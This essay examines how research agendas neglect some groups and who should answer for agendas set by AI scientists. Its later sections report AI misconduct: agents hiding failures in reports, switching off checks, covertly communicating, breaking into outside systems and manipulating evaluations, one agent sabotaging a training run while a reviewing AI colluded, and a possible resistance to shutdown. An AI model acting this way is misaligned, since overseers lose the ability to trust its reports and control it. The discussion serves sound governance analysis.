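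Sometimes the people affected do the research themselves. In Louisiana, residents of a town with a Shell plant collected air samples in buckets, which gave them grounds to challenge official assurances that the air was safe. According to Frickel and colleagues, an engineer representing Shell acknowledged that the residents' data were legitimate.

Research questions get neglected for at least three reasons, and each needs a different remedy. Few people may have a stake in the answer, as with a rare disease. The people who do may have little money or influence, as with many diseases of poor countries. Or nobody may have collected the data that would make the question easy to study.

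### Two inherited diseases

Sickle cell disease and cystic fibrosis are both rare, inherited and life-shortening, so comparing them helps to separate rarity from lack of money. In *Comparison of US Federal and Foundation Funding of Research*, Farooq, Mogayzel and colleagues (2020) compared the two using ten years of NIH records and the tax returns of the main charities for each disease.

| In the United States | Sickle cell disease | Cystic fibrosis |
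| --- | --- | --- |
| People with the disease | about 90,000 | about 30,000 |
| NIH funding per patient per year | about $800 | about $2,800 |
| Charity spending per patient per year | about $100 | about $7,700 |
| Research papers per year | 926 | 1,594 |
| New drugs approved, 2008–2018 | 1 | 4 |

Sickle cell disease is more common than cystic fibrosis, so rarity can't explain the difference. Ignorance of the biology doesn't explain it either, because sickle cell disease was the first disease whose molecular cause scientists worked out, while the gene variant behind cystic fibrosis remained unknown until 1989.

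Money and influence are more plausible explanations. Most Americans with sickle cell disease are Black, and most with cystic fibrosis are white. Farooq and colleagues point out that charities depend on donors who can afford to give. Cystic fibrosis also has one large foundation, while the study counted 11 charities for sickle cell disease. The cystic fibrosis foundation invested in early drug development, and in 2014 it sold its royalties on one drug for $3.3 billion, which it could spend on more research.

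The size of the funding gap depends partly on how it is measured. People with cystic fibrosis die younger on average, and the NIH spent a little under twice as much per death on their disease as on sickle cell disease, compared with more than three times as much per patient. By 2016 it was spending slightly more in total on sickle cell disease. The study also can't show that the extra money led to the extra drugs, and life expectancy had recently risen faster for sickle cell patients. American regulators approved the first two gene therapies for sickle cell disease in December 2023, so companies are no longer ignoring it, but patients waited a long time for treatments that the basic science had seemed to promise.

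### Whose topics win grants

Who does the research also affects which questions get funded. In *Topic choice contributes to the lower rate of NIH awards* (2019), Hoppe, Litovitz and colleagues studied 157,549 applications for the NIH's main grant for projects that scientists propose themselves. Between 2011 and 2015, 10.7% of applications from Black scientists succeeded, compared with 17.7% of those from white scientists.

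Software sorted the applications into 150 topics by the words they used. The success rate ranged from 7.5% for a topic about ovaries and fertility to 28.7% for one about the sense of smell. Eight topics accounted for 37.5% of the applications from Black scientists, and six of the eight had below-average success rates. These applications tended to be about health disparities and ways of helping patients. Among applications that reached a panel discussion, taking the topic into account narrowed the racial gap from 3.2 percentage points to 2.5, a drop of about 21%.

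Hoppe and colleagues suspected that reviewers preferred some topics for reasons other than quality, because the topics whose proposals won least often typically produced more influential papers than those whose proposals won most often. Stricter selection of proposals on the less successful topics probably doesn't fully explain this difference, because reviewers' scores hardly predicted influence in either group.

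A later analysis found little sign that reviewers disfavored the topics Black scientists most often proposed. Michael Lauer, who had worked on the first study, re-examined the 96,697 applications that were new to the NIH. *Associations of topic-specific peer review outcomes and institute and center award rates* (Lauer, Doyle and colleagues, 2021) found that 15 topics made up half of the applications from Black scientists. Reviewers sent 47.2% of all applications on these topics to discussion, compared with 45.8% of the rest, and gave the two groups similar scores. But only 8.2% of the applications on these topics won funding, compared with 8.8% of the rest.

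The difference arose because applications on the 15 topics went more often to NIH institutes with low success rates. The NIH has 24 institutes and centers that award grants, and their success rates varied from about 6% to 15%. Once Lauer and colleagues accounted for these differences, an application's topic was no longer associated with its success.

A funder can change the reviewers or their instructions if reviewers undervalue a topic. But better reviewers won't help an institute that has too little money for the applications it receives, so somebody has to move money to it. An AI scientist could have the same problem, because even a fair ranking of questions within each program wouldn't change the programs' sizes. Neither study explains most of the racial gap. The number of Black scientists who won comparable grants rose from about 175 in 2021 to just over 250 in 2022, but *Black women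 in HIV research* reports that the gap remains.

### What inventors notice

Patents show a similar link between researchers and the people they help. Koning, Samila and Ferguson (2021) examined American biomedical patents filed from 1976 to 2010. As Koning explains in an article for HealthyWomen, they used software to classify 441,504 patents as focused on women, men or neither, based on each patent's title, abstract and opening summary. All-female teams were 35% more likely than all-male teams to focus on women's health.

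The pattern held within narrow areas of invention, so it doesn't come only from women choosing fields such as gynecology. McGill University's *Patently harmful* reports that women were also more likely to ask whether a treatment for both sexes worked differently in women. Still, the researchers didn't assign people to teams at random, and a patent may never help a patient.

An earlier paper, *Inventor Gender and the Direction of Invention* (Koning, Samila and Ferguson, 2020), found that when the share of female inventors in a research area rose by 10 percentage points, the share of patents focused on women rose by 1.2 points. This happened only where women led the teams, and more women in supporting roles made no difference. The finding suggests that giving a neglected group one seat on an advisory board may not be enough to protect it.

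### How AI scientists could add to the neglect

An AI scientist is most likely to worsen the neglect that comes from missing data, because it tends to work where data are open, as the agents did in Fujimura's runs. A town without air monitors, for example, has no readings for an AI to download.

Missing research also makes the models less reliable. *SciHorizon-GENE* (2026) tested language models on questions about genes and found that they were much more accurate on heavily studied ones. This is probably because those genes appear more often in the training data, though their names may also help, since many are meaningful while neglected genes often have only a code. If an AI scientist studies the genes it is most accurate on, its papers will widen the accuracy gap for the next model.

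The choice of what to measure can also leave people's questions out. Bisht and colleagues give the example of an AI told to search for battery materials that conduct ions well. It could do this brilliantly without considering whether the batteries can be recycled. People who live near the dumps where batteries end up might have asked it to search for something else.

An AI trained to recognize important work may inherit old preferences too. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?*, had two language models score 73,489 articles from 15 health and life-science journals. One of them, GPT-OSS-120B, tended to give higher scores to work on viruses, genes and cells, and lower scores to work on surveys, patients and students. This is worrying because, in the applications that Hoppe and colleagues studied, about half of those from Black scientists involved human subjects,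 compared with 32% of those from white scientists.

The articles about patients may have been weaker on average. But the other model, Gemma 3 27B, consistently favored different topics, including machine learning, so at least one of the two must be biased. A laboratory could find out which topics its own model favors before using it to rank anything.

Using AI to stand in for people could hide the problem. *Generative artificial intelligence and the marginalization of minoritized knowledges in higher education* (2026) mentions simulated people who reproduced 85% of real people's answers to an American social survey. It warns that such results assume the people imitated belong to well-documented groups. King similarly warns that models trained mainly on English-language papers may miss knowledge recorded in other languages, and that biomedical systems may be less reliable for people underrepresented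 in the data.

### Where cheaper research helps

AI could do the most to reduce neglect in rare diseases. A disease is rare if it affects fewer than one person in 2,000, but together rare diseases affect more than 300 million people, according to *A Versatile AI Agent for Rare Disease Diagnosis and Risk Gene Prioritization* (2026). The paper describes Hygieia, an agent that searches websites and the records of similar patients to suggest a diagnosis, and looks for genes that may be responsible.

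Diagnosis matters for the research agenda as well as for the patient, because nobody can count people whose disease hasn't been identified. ABC News' *AI model helps some patients get diagnoses after years of uncertainty* (June 2026) reported on a model that had helped diagnose some people with long-unexplained illnesses. Each new diagnosis could add a little to the data that researchers lack.

*RareAgent* (2025) describes a system for finding existing drugs that might treat rare diseases. One agent proposes pairs of drugs and diseases from a database of known biological relationships. A second tries to build a chain of evidence from the drug to the symptoms, a third looks for side effects and contradictions, and a fourth directs the work. Such a system can consider diseases that would never justify a company's attention. But it needs recorded relationships to start from, so it will probably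 do best on rare diseases that somebody has already studied.

In all these examples, people deliberately directed the AI at rare diseases. The narrowing in other work seems to happen without anyone asking for it. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026) reports one example, in 219,655 research ideas collected from AI agents. Cheaper research will therefore help neglected groups mainly where someone reserves part of it for them.

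### What each safeguard costs

The simplest safeguard is to guarantee a group a share of the budget. This works even if the people choosing the rest of the agenda have never heard of the group. Proportional voting rules also guarantee shares, but these can be tiny. Patients with a disease that affects one person in 2,000 would be entitled to $5,000 of a $10 million budget, which could pay for some computer analysis but not a clinical trial.

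A larger reserved share may fund weak projects when there are few good ideas. It can also become the most the subject receives if other funders decide that the subject is now someone else's job. The NIH's institute for minority health and health disparities had $269 million in 2015, about 5% of the cancer institute's budget, and funded only 6.2% of the new applications in Lauer and colleagues' study. It received 123 of the 1,643 applications from Black scientists, so most of their proposed research depended on other institutes.

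A second safeguard is a right to propose questions. A group could require an AI scientist's owner to consider its question and give a reason for refusing. This would help people whose problem is missing from the databases, and it would take little work if the first step is a computer search. But it favors groups that are already organized, such as cystic fibrosis patients, who have a large foundation. People can now use AI to write a thousand petitions in an afternoon, so the owner would have to limit the number from each group. The right would help more if it came with funding. Hoppe and colleagues suggest that NIH institutes use discretionary funds for good applications on topics that reviewers underrate.

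Kitcher's fair-share principle divides research by disease burden, regardless of who complains. This requires good records, and Farooq and colleagues note that burden is hard to calculate for chronic genetic diseases. Giving priority to the worst off would do more for small groups with terrible illnesses, but someone has to decide how much priority to give.

Suppose 100,000 people each lose two healthy years to one disease, and 500 people each lose 60 to another. A laboratory has 1,000 hours of instrument time to divide between the diseases. It could raise each person's loss to a power before adding up the losses, with a higher power giving more weight to the people who lose the most.

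| Weight on each person's loss | Hours for the common disease | Hours for the rare disease |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Years lost (burden alone) | 870 | 130 |
| Years lost to the power 1.5 | 549 | 451 |
| Years lost squared | 182 | 818 |

The data don't show that 1.5 is the right power, even though the middle row may look fairest. With a high enough power, one extremely unlucky person could be given nearly all the hours, even if research had almost no chance of helping. A laboratory would do better to combine a modest weight with a limit on the hours any one disease can receive, and to tell people which weight it chose.

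### Consent to the use of data

In the early 1990s, members of the Havasupai Tribe in Arizona gave blood to university researchers for work on diabetes. Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration. The migration research involved a theory that conflicted with the tribe's account of its origins. Arizona State University settled the dispute in 2010 by paying $700,000 and returning the samples.

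Cases like this help explain the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics), which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019. Under these principles, Indigenous peoples have rights over data about them, both as communities and as individuals. This makes sense for genetic data, because a finding about 50 members of a community can affect how outsiders treat the other 5,000.

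Community consent takes time, and a council's decision may not reflect the wishes of all its members. Requiring consent also conflicts with filling gaps in the data, because if a community keeps its records private, AI scientists will have less data on its diseases and may study them less. One compromise is for the community to keep the data on its own computers and let an AI scientist analyze them there, only for questions the community has approved. They have to agree on this before the analysis starts, because a company can't easily remove what a model has learned from a blood sample, even if the sample itself is returned.

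### Which minorities count?

Every guaranteed share needs a list of groups, and whoever writes the list has a good deal of power. *Whose fairness?* (2026) analyzed 692 publications and found that a small set of countries, institutions and authors dominated even the research on bias in AI. The United States led in every area, and its lead was greatest in general work on fairness, which supplies the definitions applied in medicine and law. A definition built around race in America may be of little use to someone who faces caste discrimination in Nepal.

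Groups also overlap. A laboratory could reserve one share for women's health and another for the health of Black patients and still neglect uterine fibroids, which are especially common among Black women. Reserving a share for every combination of groups would be impractical, because there would soon be more shares than projects.

The owner or funder may do better to let groups apply, and judge each group's needs, than to fix a list of groups in advance. They could ask how much the people stand to lose, whether anyone else is studying the problem, and whether the group could pay for the research itself. People with rare cancers and people with polluted wells could both qualify, without anyone deciding which group better counts as a minority. Someone would still have to look for people who never apply, such as patients without a diagnosis.

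### When people want research stopped

Some groups want less research about themselves. In 2021, researchers at the University of Cambridge and elsewhere paused Spectrum 10K, a study meant to collect DNA from 10,000 autistic people in Britain. Many autistic people feared that the results would eventually lead to prenatal screening. Others wanted the study to go ahead because it might explain health problems that often accompany autism.

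Such splits are common. Frickel and colleagues describe a minority of breast cancer campaigners who thought scientists were neglecting research on environmental causes, which most campaigners didn't consider worth pursuing. A funder who consults only the largest patients' organization may therefore leave out a minority within the minority.

People have a strong claim to refuse the use of their own bodies and data. Their claim to stop everyone else from studying a subject is weaker, particularly when others in the same position want answers. This second claim is stronger if the research could mainly serve to harm them, as with software that picks out members of an ethnic group in photographs.

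AI scientists weaken communities' practical power to refuse research. Spectrum 10K needed thousands of volunteers, but an AI scientist could study autism using genetic data that people gave to other projects years ago. Frickel and colleagues report that pressure from groups such as animal rights campaigners can lead scientists to avoid a field even when money is available, but protests wouldn't deter an AI scientist. A community's veto would therefore have to apply to the databases and the AI scientist's owner.

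Other groups object to research because they think it delays action. In the early 1990s, Greenpeace and a US–Canadian advisory commission wanted governments to presume that all chlorinated industrial chemicals were dangerous. The chemical industry wanted scientists to assess each chemical separately. Critics replied that there were far too many for this to work.

AI scientists could test many more chemicals than people can, but 10,000 chemicals form nearly 50 million pairs, and some may be harmful only together. A company could cite the unfinished tests for decades as a reason to keep selling its products. Here the group is really asking for a decision despite the uncertainty, which a bigger share of the research budget wouldn't provide.

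### People not yet born

Future people can't propose questions, give consent or complain. Economists often give benefits less weight the later they arrive. At a discount rate of 3% a year, saving one life now counts as much as saving 19 lives a century from now. At 1%, it counts as much as saving 2.7. Future people may be richer than we are, which is a reason to give less weight to their money, but an early death in 2126 will be as bad for the person who dies as an early death is today.

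Counting future people equally creates the opposite problem, because there could be so many of them that their interests would outweigh those of everyone alive. Research on sickle cell disease would then lose out to almost any project with a small chance of helping humanity forever. Anyone who claims to represent future people can also claim almost anything on their behalf, because none of them can object.

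Reserving a limited share of funding for research that can't wait would avoid much of this difficulty. It could pay for recording the last speakers of a language, collecting seeds from a disappearing forest or storing ice from a shrinking glacier. Future scientists can't do this work once the speakers, forest or ice are gone, though they can still look for better superconductors. The share should probably be small, because the money could otherwise help people who need it now.

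## Who answers for the choice?

A reserved share protects a neglected group only if someone has to answer for it when the money goes elsewhere. Bovens (2007) offers a strict test for this in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court, an auditor or a professional body. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. These can be informal, such as bad publicity that ends a career.

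By this definition, openness and consultation aren't enough for accountability. A laboratory could publish every hypothesis its AI scientist considered even if no one in particular had to read the list or could demand a better one. Consultation falls short because it happens before a decision, and accountability mostly comes afterward.

### Panels, companies, citizens and machines

The members of a grant panel rarely answer for their scores. Outsiders have to question the funding agency instead, whose head answers to a minister, who answers to parliament. But Bovens warns of "the problem of many hands", in which a decision passes through so many committees that nobody can tell who made it. Outsiders can hold the whole organization accountable, or its head, or any of its members, or each person for their own part. A small panel could make individual accountability possible by recording each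 member's vote. If three members of a health fund's panel favor a company that pays them, the other two shouldn't share the blame.

A company answers to several forums, including its investors, the courts and regulators. Investors can remove a manager who uses too much machine time on an unprofitable drug. The company is then fully accountable for its agenda, but to investors who want a profit. Bovens's definition doesn't require the forum to include the people who need the research, so it's worth asking whom a company answers to before praising its accountability.

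A mini-public disbands when its work is done, and nobody can vote its members out. They may explain their choice well, but seldom to anyone with power over them. They might do better as the forum that holds the AI's operator to account. The survivors, parents and nurses who divided a charity's budget in January could question the operator in December and withhold the next year's money. Bovens notes that public panels often lack the power to judge and impose consequences, so the charity would have to grant that power explicitly.

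An AI's explanations may be wrong, even though it can produce them at any hour and answer as many questions as people ask. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites evidence that agents sometimes give reasons that don't reflect what drove their actions, or write reports that conceal failures.

A bigger problem is that consequences don't restrain today's AI systems the way they restrain people. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, points out that people who misuse authority know they may lose some of it. Engineers can retrain an AI or switch it off, but today's systems have no career or reputation to protect. An AI can foresee that a shortcut will ruin an experiment and still have nothing to lose by taking it. Developers could try to build a system that cared about its own future, but DeBardeleben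 warns that it might resist being shut down or hide its defects to keep its authority.

### The responsibility gap

If an AI can't answer for its choices, people have to. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that this can be unfair to them, because we can justly hold someone responsible only for what they control. When an ordinary machine works as the manual describes, we hold the operator responsible, because the manual told them what to expect. If the machine doesn't work that way, we hold the manufacturer responsible. But a machine that learns keeps changing its own behavior, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict it.

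Matthias imagines an elevator that learns the traffic patterns in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and she misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually fall as far as possible, but not that the elevator will behave well on a given morning. Because the elevator learns by trial and error, it will make some errors. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control over it to be blamed. He thinks society won't give up such machines, so it needs a new way to deal with this gap in responsibility.

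One reply is that companies already answer for autopilots and medical devices, and can answer for AI too. DeBardeleben thinks this is partly right. Liability gives a company a reason to be careful, but it applies after the damage is done, so the company still needs controls that stop bad actions before they happen.

Another reply is that people can foresee that a machine will make mistakes, even if they can't foresee which ones, so whoever switches it on has accepted that risk. Matthias himself allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning elevators without proper warnings.

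Bovens's account suggests a third reply, because someone can have a duty to explain a failure without being guilty of it. A minister answers for officials she has never met, and everyone knows this when she takes the job. A laboratory could similarly decide in advance who will answer for its AI's agenda. If something goes wrong despite sensible precautions, that person may deserve little blame but would still have to explain what happened.

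The responsibility gap also seems narrower for research agendas than for elevators. An elevator chooses a floor in seconds, while a research program runs for months, so someone could inspect it at any point, and not inspecting it is a human decision. The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Science Research—but Raise Ethical Red Flags* reports a warning that heavy reliance on AI may leave no clear human responsible for errors. This could easily happen, but mostly because institutions had failed to name someone responsible.

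### Could the AI be responsible instead?

Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, argue that an AI research agent couldn't be morally responsible for its work. Their example is a three-year-old who breaks a plate in a gift shop. The child caused the damage, but the parent is responsible. To be morally responsible, the child would have to understand her duties and be motivated to follow them. Resnik and colleagues find too little evidence that current AI systems meet either condition. They think these capacities depend on things like consciousness, a personal history and emotions such as guilt. They therefore want the people who use AI research agents to oversee the work, disclose the AI's part in it and answer for the results.

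Resnik and colleagues accept that philosophers disagree about what moral agency requires, and that future AI systems might have it. Companies also complicate the argument, because courts hold them liable even though they feel no guilt. Liability works on companies because they have money to lose. DeBardeleben's point that an AI has nothing at stake is therefore a stronger reason for keeping people accountable than an AI's lack of feelings. Resnik and colleagues would answer that legal status doesn't settle a moral question.

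The philosopher Neil Levy agrees that an AI can't answer for a paper, but he argues in *Responsibility is not required for authorship* (2024) that a scientific author doesn't have to. Even if he is right, a laboratory could list an AI as an author and still name a person who has to defend the research agenda.

### Who decides what

Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, proposes that people set the goals and acceptable risks, while AI agents choose the methods. Funders would reward independently checked progress toward a goal instead of paying for a project planned in advance. He borrows from Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who studied how communities manage shared resources. She distinguished three levels of rules, which might look like this in a laboratory:

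- Constitutional rules settle who has authority, such as who sits on the governing board and who can remove them.
- Collective-choice rules settle how the board makes policy, including how it votes on goals and limits.
- Operational rules govern daily work, such as which experiments the AI may start by itself.

An AI could have a lot of freedom under the operational rules but no power to change the other two kinds of rules. Törnberg would hold an identifiable person or organization that operates the agents accountable, because a copied or renamed agent can't keep a reputation. He also wants recorded decisions and independent appeals. He developed these proposals mainly for journals run by AI agents, one of which he operates, but they suit a research agenda too.

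Törnberg admits that rules made for people may not work on AI agents. He suggests giving similar groups of agents different rules and comparing the results. These experiments could show which rules keep agents working toward a goal, but not whether anyone had the right to set that goal.

DeBardeleben wants every ranking rule to have an owner in the institution and a record of its changes. A laboratory should also sort an AI's possible actions into advice, actions that need approval, and actions it may take on its own. Drafting a proposal could be advice, while booking a scarce instrument might need approval. Anything with serious consequences needs a named owner, even if no person chose the individual steps.

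### Ten thousand materials

DeBardeleben's search for a material that can survive an extreme environment narrows 10,000 candidates to two, and it is a good case for trying this out. DeBardeleben doesn't assign every decision or say who could appeal, so the table shows one way to do both.

| Decision | Who decides | What to record | Who could appeal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Set the goal and acceptable risks | The governing board | The alternatives and the reasons | Funders, and people who would bear the risks |
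| Propose 10,000 compositions | The agents, autonomously | Their assumptions, and which elements they left out | A scientist who thinks a whole class of materials is missing |
| Cut them to 40 | The agents, using a rule with a named owner | The rule, every change to it, and all the scores | A scientist who thinks the rule misjudges a material |
| Choose six to make | Program staff, advised by the agents | What each test could reveal, and how the result would change the search | Colleagues whose candidates lost |
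| Choose two to measure | The project leader | Whether knowledge or urgency came first, and why | Other users of the instrument |
| Accept a result as evidence | Reviewers from outside the search | Calibration, processing history and the simulation's assumptions | Anyone who gets a different result |

Whoever owns the ranking rule may have more influence than the project leader, even though the leader's choice commits the instrument. The cut to 40 removes 9,960 candidates, and no person looks at most of them. Suppose the rule gives 80% of the weight to strength and 20% to cheapness. Alloy P scores 90 for strength and 40 for cheapness, for a total of 80. Alloy Q scores 80 and 75, for a total of 79. If one place is left among the 40, P gets it, and the project leader never hears of Q. With weights of 70% and 30%, P's total falls to 75 and Q's to 78.5, so Q gets the place instead.

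An appeal against the last cut has to come before the measurements, because instrument time can't be recovered once it is used. To test the earlier cut, the program could make one of its six samples from a material the simulations had rejected. If that material did well, the owner of the ranking rule would have to explain why it was rejected. DeBardeleben similarly recommends reserving some capacity for experiments that could overturn a program's assumptions.

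### When methods change the goal

Törnberg's division works best if people don't mind how the agents reach the goal, but people often do mind. Suppose a board asks for a better treatment for childhood asthma, and the AI studies adults because more of their records are available. The AI has technically only chosen a method, but children may wait longer for a drug that works for them.

DeBardeleben describes an agent that has to fix a failed physics simulation. The agent could make the simulation finish by accepting a less precise answer or by switching off the check that revealed the problem. Either choice would hide evidence the scientists need. A laboratory should therefore require approval for some choices of method, including whom or what the AI experiments on, how much evidence is enough and what counts as success.

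Sub-questions can also drift. The agents in the materials search might find their simulations unreliable, start improving them, and then investigate why the improved version runs slowly. Each step makes sense, but after six months the program could have excellent software and no new material. DeBardeleben recommends audits that follow the whole sequence of decisions, since a reviewer who sees only the latest step will probably approve it.

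Agents strayed much further in an internal OpenAI cybersecurity test in July 2026. Törnberg reports that about 1,200 agents were supposed to work in isolation but found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to learn about the test. DeBardeleben thinks that after the barriers around the AI failed, it was still pursuing the goal OpenAI had set. Törnberg emphasizes that the agents developed shared aims of their own, including manipulating their evaluations. On either account, giving the agents a goal did not keep their methods within acceptable limits.

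### Approval by routine

People can't give real attention to thousands of approvals, which limits how much requiring more of them would help. Someone who spent one minute on each of the 9,960 rejected materials would need 166 hours, or about four working weeks.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who repeatedly approve an agent's requests stop looking closely, and that long reliance on automation also weakens the skills they need to judge its work. If developers then train the AI on these approvals as signs of success, it may learn to write plans that people approve without checking carefully.

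Much of their evidence comes from programmers and chatbot users, and some of it is self-reported, so the effect on people who supervise research could be smaller. They consider the objection that users will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, and reply that a search engine returns results for someone to judge, while an agent takes actions that someone has to authorize as they happen. This seems right for fast-moving agents, but a committee that reviews an agenda once a month has more time to think.

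Several of their remedies would suit the materials search. Before seeing the AI's ranking, reviewers could write down which kinds of material they would test. The laboratory could slip into the list of 40 a composition known to crumble in the heat, and give reviewers a break or more training if they approve it. It could also rotate reviewers and avoid choosing people who benefit when the work goes ahead. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse to judge performance.

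A second AI could check more decisions, but it might share the first one's blind spots. DeBardeleben describes simulated tests by Anthropic in which an agent sabotaged a training run it opposed. The AI reviewing its work declined to report the sabotage because it shared the objection. A reviewer with different information and a different task would be a better check than another copy of the same model.

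The laboratory should probably ask for fewer approvals and take each one more seriously. Two people arguing about the ranking rule for a day would do more good than a month of clicking "approve" on its results.

### Dangerous research

The right to choose between useful projects doesn't include the right to endanger people outside the laboratory. A group of patients might unanimously want a study that made a virus more contagious, but their neighbors would share the risk. The same is true if scientists, investors or an AI choose the study. Limits on dangerous research therefore need to be decided separately, whoever sets the rest of the agenda.

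DeBardeleben argues that analysts and AI agents can estimate a risk, but an authorized person or body has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk. A safety body should make that decision before anyone ranks the experiments. Otherwise, a hazardous experiment could rank first because it would be informative enough to outweigh its risk.

Topic bans alone won't work, because an AI could divide a forbidden project into questions that each look harmless. King warns that AI scientists could connect scientific reasoning directly to dangerous physical actions, so it makes sense to control those actions too. DeBardeleben would grant access to hazardous materials and sensitive data based on the intended purpose and on evidence that the system behaves reliably. The laboratory would also need a way to stop the robots immediately.

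A body that can only reject experiments may become too cautious, since people will blame it for an accident but not for a vaccine that was never developed because it blocked the research. Researchers should therefore be able to appeal its decisions. But a full public explanation of why an experiment is dangerous could reveal how to do it, so the appeal may have to go to a small group of cleared experts. This is less accountable than a public hearing, but it is probably the best option for the few cases that need it.

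### What the law requires

Current law regulates how people do research much more than who chooses its topics. In the United States, laboratories must register with the government before handling certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, whether a person or a machine proposed the experiment. An executive order of May 2025 also paused federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which can make a pathogen more harmful or contagious, pending a new policy. Funding rules like this have less effect on a company that spends its own money.

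The European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Mitchell and colleagues write that the people in charge must be able to spot anomalies, avoid relying too heavily on the system, and override it. But the act exempts AI built and used solely for scientific research and development, which may exclude many AI scientists.

American rules on research misconduct cover made-up data and plagiarism. According to Resnik and colleagues, an institution can find a scientist guilty of misconduct for acting recklessly, even without intending to deceive. They think using AI to conduct research without reviewing its output would count as reckless, though they say such a case would be highly novel. The rules wouldn't apply to a scientist whose AI did honest work on a pointless question.

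Funders and journals have added rules of their own. In 2025 the NIH announced that it wouldn't regard applications substantially developed by AI as the applicants' original ideas, and limited each lead researcher to six applications a year. An influential group of medical journal editors has asked journals since 2023 to make authors disclose their use of AI, according to *The ethics of using artificial intelligence in scientific research*. The NIH's rule comes closest to governing the agenda, because applicants have to supply the ideas themselves. But it covers only the application, and an AI scientist may choose most of its questions after the grant has arrived. A funder could close that gap by specifying in the grant who, by name, will answer for those questions and on what date.
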